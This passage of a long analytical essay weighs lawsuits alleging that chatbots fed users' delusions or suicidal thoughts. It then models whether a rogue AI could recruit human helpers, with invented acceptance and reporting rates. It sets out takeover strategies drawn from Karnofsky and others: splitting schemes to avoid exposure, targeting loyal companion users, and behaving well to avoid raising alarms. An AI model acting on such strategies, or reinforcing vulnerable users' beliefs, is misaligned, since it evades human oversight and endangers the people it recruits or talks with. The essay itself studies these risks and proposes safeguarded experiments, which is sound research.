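| Soelberg | Allegations and chats posted online | Not among the reported claims | Alleged, for his delusions | Alleged |
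| Raine | Allegations | Not the main claim | Alleged, for his suicidal thoughts | Alleged |

Only the Gavalas suit alleges that a chatbot proposed violence, and no court has ruled on that claim. More often, the chatbot agrees with someone who is already in trouble. This is a serious fault in a product that troubled people use, but it is weak evidence that people do what chatbots tell them.

### How many people are at risk?

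Four cases cannot show how often any of this happens. To work that out, researchers would need to know how many people use chatbots in a similar state and what would have happened to them otherwise. For deaths, the quantity of interest is

extra deaths = users × (death rate with the chatbot − death rate the same people would have had without it)

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Then 10,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and many of them would leave conversations about their despair for their families to find.

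Now suppose the chatbot raises the risk by 1 per cent. It would cause 100 extra deaths a year, but nobody would see the increase in the overall figures, because chance alone moves a total of 10,000 by up to about 200 in either direction in most years. If the chatbot instead lowered the risk by 1 per cent, it would save 100 lives a year, but those people would not appear in any lawsuit.

OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how many of its weekly users show signs of crisis. The estimates give some sense of scale for the documented cases, but they measure users' distress, not harm done by ChatGPT. A woman who tells ChatGPT she wants to die may have felt that way for years, and she may have received a good answer. Weekly figures are also hard to convert into a yearly total, because the same person can be in crisis for many weeks.

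Anthropic's 2026 study of disempowerment patterns bears more directly on obedience. It covers ways an AI can leave people less able to judge or act for themselves, including cases where users treat the AI as an authority and act on what it tells them. The study draws on real conversations, so it avoids the bias of lawsuits, which are filed after serious harm has occurred.

Chat logs record what people type, but most of their actions happen elsewhere. A user may claim to have sent an angry letter without sending it, or may send it and never return to say so. The randomised trial on personal advice had the same weakness. The share of conversations also can't be read as a share of people, because someone who consults a chatbot about every decision adds hundreds of conversations to the total, while a cautious user adds two or three.

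### Did the chatbots cause it?

The companies' defenders can point out that illness and hardship preceded the chatbot conversations. Chail had been hearing voices since childhood. Soelberg had divorced in 2018 and struggled with alcohol, according to the complaint filed for his own estate. People who are becoming ill may also turn to chatbots because they are lonely or frightened, so heavy use may be partly a symptom. Chail's psychosis may have begun up to three months before he created Sarai, which is consistent with this explanation.

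This argument is weaker than it looks, because a person who is already ill can still be pushed further, and the families' central complaint is that the chatbots were dangerous to such people. Not every family accepts that there was an earlier problem. In a suit against Google that reached a federal court in November 2026, a North Carolina couple allege that their 13-year-old daughter was healthy before she used Gemini on a school laptop (Atkins, 2026, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

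How the cases became public is a bigger problem for generalising from them. The same law firm, Edelson, represents the Gavalas and Raine families and filed the state suit for the estate of Soelberg's mother. A firm presumably takes cases it thinks it can win, with dramatic transcripts and a rich defendant, so these are likely to be among the clearest examples. Many other cases may be unknown, because a family has to get into the account and read the conversations before it can suspect anything.

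Chat logs also make a chatbot's role in these cases easier to see than anyone else's. If Chail had confided in a friend who told him he was not mad, there would probably be no record of it.

None of these cases has a comparison, so nobody knows how people as ill as Chail or Soelberg would have fared with no chatbot, or with one that disagreed with them. Clinical case series published in 2025 and 2026, in which doctors describe several patients whose illness seemed to involve a chatbot, provide some of the missing evidence. A doctor can establish when symptoms began, what the patient was like before and whether the patient improved after he stopped using the chatbot. But case series also lack a comparison group, and they include only patients who were ill enough to see a doctor and whose doctor thought the chatbot's role was worth reporting.

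Six weeks after his arrest, when he presumably no longer had the app, Chail told staff at Broadmoor that three other imaginary figures had gone but that Sarai was still with him. Sarai disappeared only after he started antipsychotic medication. This suggests that his illness was sustaining the belief by then, but it does not show what had strengthened the belief in the first place. This kind of evidence is also hard to interpret. Three psychiatrists with access to Chail, his journal and the chats could not agree on whether he had been psychotic.

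Lawsuits may not establish whether chatbots cause violence or self-harm. Jones notes that Google and the companion chatbot company Character.AI agreed early in 2026 to settle with the family of a Florida teenager who died in 2024. Such settlements normally leave the question of cause undecided. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI could win on either point without a judge deciding whether ChatGPT encouraged him. Even a verdict for a family would concern only one person, and the family would only have to show that its claim was more likely true than not.

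The companies could produce much better evidence than the courts. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to a chatbot that encourages violence, but a company that develops a new safeguard can introduce it for a randomly chosen half of its users first. If fewer users in that half later showed signs of crisis or described plans to hurt someone, the difference would be a fair measure of the harm the old version had been doing, although it would include only harm that the safeguard prevents and that shows up in what users write. Linking the two groups to hospital or death records would be better still, but it would require strict privacy rules and, because these outcomes are rare, millions of users.

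## Whether the experiments predict recruitment by a rogue AI

People in these experiments renamed files, gave electric shocks and walked towards gunfire because a machine told them to. Whether a rogue AI could get human help in the same way depends on the experiments' external validity, meaning how far their results hold for other people, settings and stakes. The share of people who would help may be much lower outside the laboratory. That share may also matter little, because a rogue AI would not need most people to help it.

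### How the settings differ

Nearly all the experiments took place under a university's name, and participants could assume that somebody had approved what the machine asked. A rogue AI would have no such backing, so in this respect the laboratory figures probably overstate how many people would obey one. The restaurant hoaxes and the Harvard robot's food-delivery disguise suggest that the bias is smaller if the AI lies about who it works for.

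Participants also had reason to think that nobody would come to serious harm, so the obedience rates are again too high as estimates of how many people would comply with an openly dangerous request. They may be too low for a disguised request, because an unwitting helper sees nothing to object to.

Most sessions lasted no more than a few hours. Someone who agrees to a week-long job has time to worry about it and back out, so short sessions probably overstate how many people would finish. They probably also understate the influence of a chatbot that someone has had months to become attached to.

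Participants usually had nobody to consult, so the experiments overstate obedience among people who can ask someone else for advice. Nearly all the nurses who could talk to colleagues about an overdose of Valium held back, though their familiarity with the drug may also have contributed. An AI could ask its helpers to keep quiet, but it would have trouble enforcing this.

Participants who refused faced little more than an awkward moment, so the experiments may underestimate obedience to an AI that could stop someone's wages or publish their secrets. They overestimate obedience to plainly criminal instructions, because nobody in the laboratory risked prison by complying.

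Nobody knows how large any of these biases is, so they cannot be added up. The laboratory figures probably greatly overstate how many people would comply with an open request to do something terrible. Obedience experiments are barely relevant to errands that look harmless, and the people who ran an unknown program for a cent are a closer comparison.

### Do laboratory results hold up elsewhere?

Psychologists have tested this by comparing effects measured both in the laboratory and in the field. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared 38 pairs of effects on topics such as aggression, helping and leadership, and found that the results agreed well, with a correlation of 0.73. Anonymity, for example, increased aggression by 0.57 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.44 outside it. Some pairs disagreed, however. Ingratiating oneself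 with someone improved their opinion by 0.38 standard deviations in university studies but had almost no effect in the field (−0.07).

The research on aggression is the closest of these to Milgram's. *External Validity of "Trivial" Experiments* (Anderson and Bushman, 1997) examined it separately and also found considerable agreement. But aggression research is mostly about what makes people hurt others of their own accord, and none of the 38 later pairs concerned obedience.

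In 2012 Gregory Mitchell repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons of laboratory and field effects. The overall correlation was again about 0.7, according to Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* It was 0.89 for occupational psychology but only 0.53 for social psychology, the field to which obedience research belongs. Squaring these correlations shows that laboratory effects account for 79 per cent of the variation in field effects in occupational psychology and 28 per cent in social psychology.

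In 30 of the 217 comparisons, the effect in the field was in the opposite direction from the effect in the lab. Only two of the 71 effects from occupational psychology reversed, and reversals were nearly ten times as likely in social psychology. Large effects were more consistent between the lab and the field than small ones.

Mitchell's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, is that occupational psychologists try to bring the workplace into the laboratory. Social psychologists more often try to produce the feelings of a real situation with quite different materials, as Milgram did with his shock generator. If Mitchell is right, the experiments that best predict recruitment are those that resemble it, such as one that offers participants paid work from an unknown client. He concluded that researchers have to judge external validity "finding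 by finding, setting by setting".

Some accounts of Mitchell's results are more favorable. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) quotes a textbook by Myers and Twenge that cites him for the claim that field studies have mirrored laboratory effects in many areas, especially when the effects were large. The passage is right about large effects, but it does not mention that some effects reversed direction outside the laboratory. It also lists helping among the areas of agreement, although in the 1999 comparison the difference between men and women in helping had opposite directions in the laboratory and the field.

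Later work on political science and other social sciences gives a similar figure. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2014) reanalysed parallel lab and field experiments and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of results. They warned that how researchers choose which experiments to compare may distort this figure.

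These correlations describe differences between conditions and don't measure how many people do something. If every field effect were half the size of its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1. The essay *Do effect sizes in psychology laboratory experiments mean anything in reality* argues that the size of a laboratory effect is not a reliable guide to its size in real life. We can therefore reasonably expect, with some risk of being wrong, that isolating people would make them more compliant outside the laboratory too. But the 90 per cent who pressed ten switches for a robot in Poland is not a reasonable estimate of how many strangers on the internet would comply.

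### Why the average may be the wrong number

Even if the laboratory figures are so inflated that only 1 per cent of people would accept a rogue AI's request, the AI could keep asking, as the restaurant caller did. As with his calls, the chance that at least one person accepts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that each person accepts and n is the number of people asked. At 1 per cent, an AI that approached 300 people would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. Both the 1 per cent and the 300 are invented.

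Experiments of the usual size cannot rule out a low acceptance rate. When nobody in a study of n people accepts, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n. If all 300 participants in a study refused, the result would still be compatible with a 1 per cent acceptance rate. At that rate, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the next 300 people would accept.

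The formula assumes that people decide independently and are all equally likely to accept, and neither assumption is likely to be true. If there is an even chance that the AI's story convinces 2 per cent of people and an even chance that it convinces nobody, the average acceptance rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of recruiting at least one of 300 people falls to 50 per cent. The AI may also have few people to choose from. If it needs someone with access to a particular laboratory and only 40 people have that access, a 1 per cent acceptance rate gives it a 33 per cent chance of recruiting one.

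Asking also carries a risk, because somebody may report the approach. Let r be the chance that a person does so. People who ignore the message make no difference, so the only ones who count are those who accept or report. The chance of getting k recruits before the first report is

(p ÷ (p + r))ᵏ

If 1 per cent of people accept and 5 per cent report the approach, the chance of gaining one recruit before the first report is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or one in six. The chance of gaining three is one in 216. These rates are invented, and the table shows how much the results depend on them.

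| Whom the AI approaches | Accept | Report | One recruit before a report | Three recruits before a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, with a suspicious request | 1% | 5% | 17% | 0.5% |
| The same, but only one report in 20 leads to action | 1% | 0.25% | 80% | 51% |
| Strangers, with an innocent-looking paid job | 20% | 1% | 95% | 86% |
| Devoted users of a companion chatbot | 50% | 1% | 98% | 94% |

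(In the second row, the 0.25 per cent counts only the reports that lead to action.)

These figures assume that the AI approaches people one at a time and that the first effective report stops it at once. In practice, an investigation takes time. If the AI can approach d more people before anyone stops it, the chance of at least one recruit is

1 − (r ÷ (p + r)) × (1 − p)ᵈ

In the first row of the table, another 100 approaches would raise the chance from 17 to 70 per cent, which is enough for a task as quick as the TaskRabbit job.

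A longer plan, by contrast, gives recruits time to change their minds and tell someone. Suppose the AI has ten helpers who know what they are doing, and each has a 2 per cent chance of telling someone in any given month. The chance that all ten stay silent for a year is about 9 per cent (0.98¹²⁰).

So the outcome depends at least as much on reporting as on willingness, and obedience experiments hardly ever measure reporting. They end after recording whether people did as the machine asked.

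### Is recruitment easy?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that a rogue AI could recruit people in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He asked readers to assume that AIs were coordinating to overthrow humanity and needed property and servers that nobody would shut down. He wrote that they could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. The allies would make money by following the AIs' instructions, then use it to rent servers and buy property. Because the property would officially belong to humans, he thought the authorities would find the danger hard to detect.

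The calculation partly supports this. Renting a server for a client is ordinary business, so many people would agree to do it and few would see anything to report. But people who knowingly shelter a rogue AI have to keep doing so, and any of them could go to the police.

Karnofsky also imagined several hundred million copies of an AI at work. More copies can send more messages, but reports would rise in proportion, and p ÷ (p + r) does not depend on how many people are approached. Copies would help only if they ran separate schemes, so that exposing one did not expose the rest. If 1,000 schemes each had the odds in the first row, there would be a 99 per cent chance that at least one got three recruits before a report. The other schemes would generate about 995 reports. Whether those stopped the AIs would depend on whether anyone noticed that the reports were connected.

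*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively suggests that he left out the likely geopolitics and the messiness of real events. Messiness could hurt a rogue AI if its recruits quarrel or lose interest, or help it if police forces in different countries never share information.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more pessimistic. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superhuman AI leads by default to humans losing control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). An AI that understood people far better than people do could presumably pick those most likely to agree and least likely to talk. This would raise p and lower r, making human refusal a minor obstacle. But this assumes the AI has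 that ability, and experiments in which a small robot asks students to rename files cannot test whether it would. According to a review in Lawfare, whether a misaligned AI would succeed is one of the questions the book does not settle.

Karnofsky himself has made some of the best arguments that recruitment would be hard. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he doubted that an AI could talk strangers into doing whatever it wanted, because "changing someone's behaviour is really hard." He pointed to election campaigns, which use a great deal of money and talent but change very few votes.

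The petition experiments, published since then, weaken this argument a little, though the chatbots mostly moved people who already agreed with the cause. The calculation weakens it more, because a recruiter can succeed by persuading one person in 300, while a campaign has to move thousands of voters and fails if its effect on the average voter is tiny.

His argument about exposure is stronger. If an AI did something alarming, people would trust it less, watch it more closely and perhaps shut it off. "You want to raise as few alarms as you can," he said, putting himself in the AI's position. He thought its ideal strategy might be to behave perfectly and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. On this view, a rogue AI might avoid recruiting strangers even if many would agree to help, because a single report could harm it more than a helper would benefit it.

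This deterrent works only if reports lead to action. Karnofsky noted that many customers use AI models under agreements that every record of the conversation is deleted, so investigators might never establish that an AI was responsible for an incident. A recruit who went to the police with a strange story might then have no evidence to support it, as in the second row of the table.

He was also much more worried about an AI recruiting its friends than recruiting strangers. He asked what would happen if 1 or 10 per cent of the population had an AI companion they were "totally loyal to". Those people would be likely to help the AI and unlikely to report it, and it would already know who they were. He suggested that they might also defend it in public, which would make exposure less damaging to the AI. There is little evidence that companions can inspire this kind of loyalty, and it rests largely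 on untested allegations like those in the Gavalas suit. But laboratory experiments with strangers are less able to refute this part of the argument for easy recruitment than any other.

Whether people would obey a rogue AI matters only for as long as AI systems need people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could keep itself going without any humans alive. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. If Lee is right, human refusal is a lasting safeguard, at least where the people an AI depends on can tell they are working for it.

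### What a better test would look like

The decisive experiment would have an AI with no visible owner ask thousands of people, who did not know they were in a study, to help with something seriously dangerous. Researchers would count how many agreed and how many reported the request. No ethics committee would approve this. Some participants would set out to commit a crime, others would be frightened, and the police would waste time on a plot that did not exist. Those who agreed would have to live with knowing that they had. Publishing the most successful message would also make it available to anyone who wanted to use it.

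A more modest version could still remove much of the laboratory's influence. People could join a research panel for a year and agree that a stranger might at some point send them a misleading but harmless request, which the researchers would explain afterwards. The request would arrive months later through an ordinary job site, with the site's permission. Many companies already test their staff similarly with fake phishing emails. Some participants would guess that the request was a test, so the researchers would need to ask afterwards who had guessed and analyse those people separately.

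The job could be to rent a small server and hand over the password, which is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. The researchers would control the server, so nobody could misuse it. They could randomly vary whether the client said it was an AI or a person, whether it named an organisation, and whether it asked the worker to keep the job secret. They would record who accepted, who finished, who asked someone else for advice and who reported the client, as well as how long reporting took and whether the site acted on it. These measurements would replace the invented values of p, r and d, at least for mild requests.

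The study would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an acceptance rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent. To show that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, it would need about 3,000 people, none of whom accepted.

An AI could do most of the recruiting. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), AI agents set the requirements for participants, wrote the code and created a complete draft study on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. An ethics committee had approved the work, and a person checked the draft before launching it for 288 participants. The agents could have launched it themselves, but the researchers chose to keep that step manual. The same safeguard would suit a recruitment experiment, with a person approving the messages before the AI sent them. The Prolific study isn't evidence that people obey AI, because its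 participants had signed up to take part in research.

Testing Karnofsky's worry about companions would require a different design. Researchers could have half the participants talk to a chatbot every day for three months while the other half did not, and then have the same chatbot ask everyone for the same odd favour. They would have to screen out people at risk and stop if anyone became distressed. These safeguards would exclude some of the people most likely to become devoted to a chatbot, so the result would probably understate the effect.

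Harm is the hardest part to study. With everyone's consent, a chatbot could ask people to take a pound from another participant's earnings, or to give that participant a mild shock of the kind Caspar used. The researchers would first make clear that they did not endorse the request. If people become less willing as the harm gets worse, the share who agreed would be an upper limit on the share who would do something terrible when asked in the same way. This limit would not apply to people who did not know what they were helping with.
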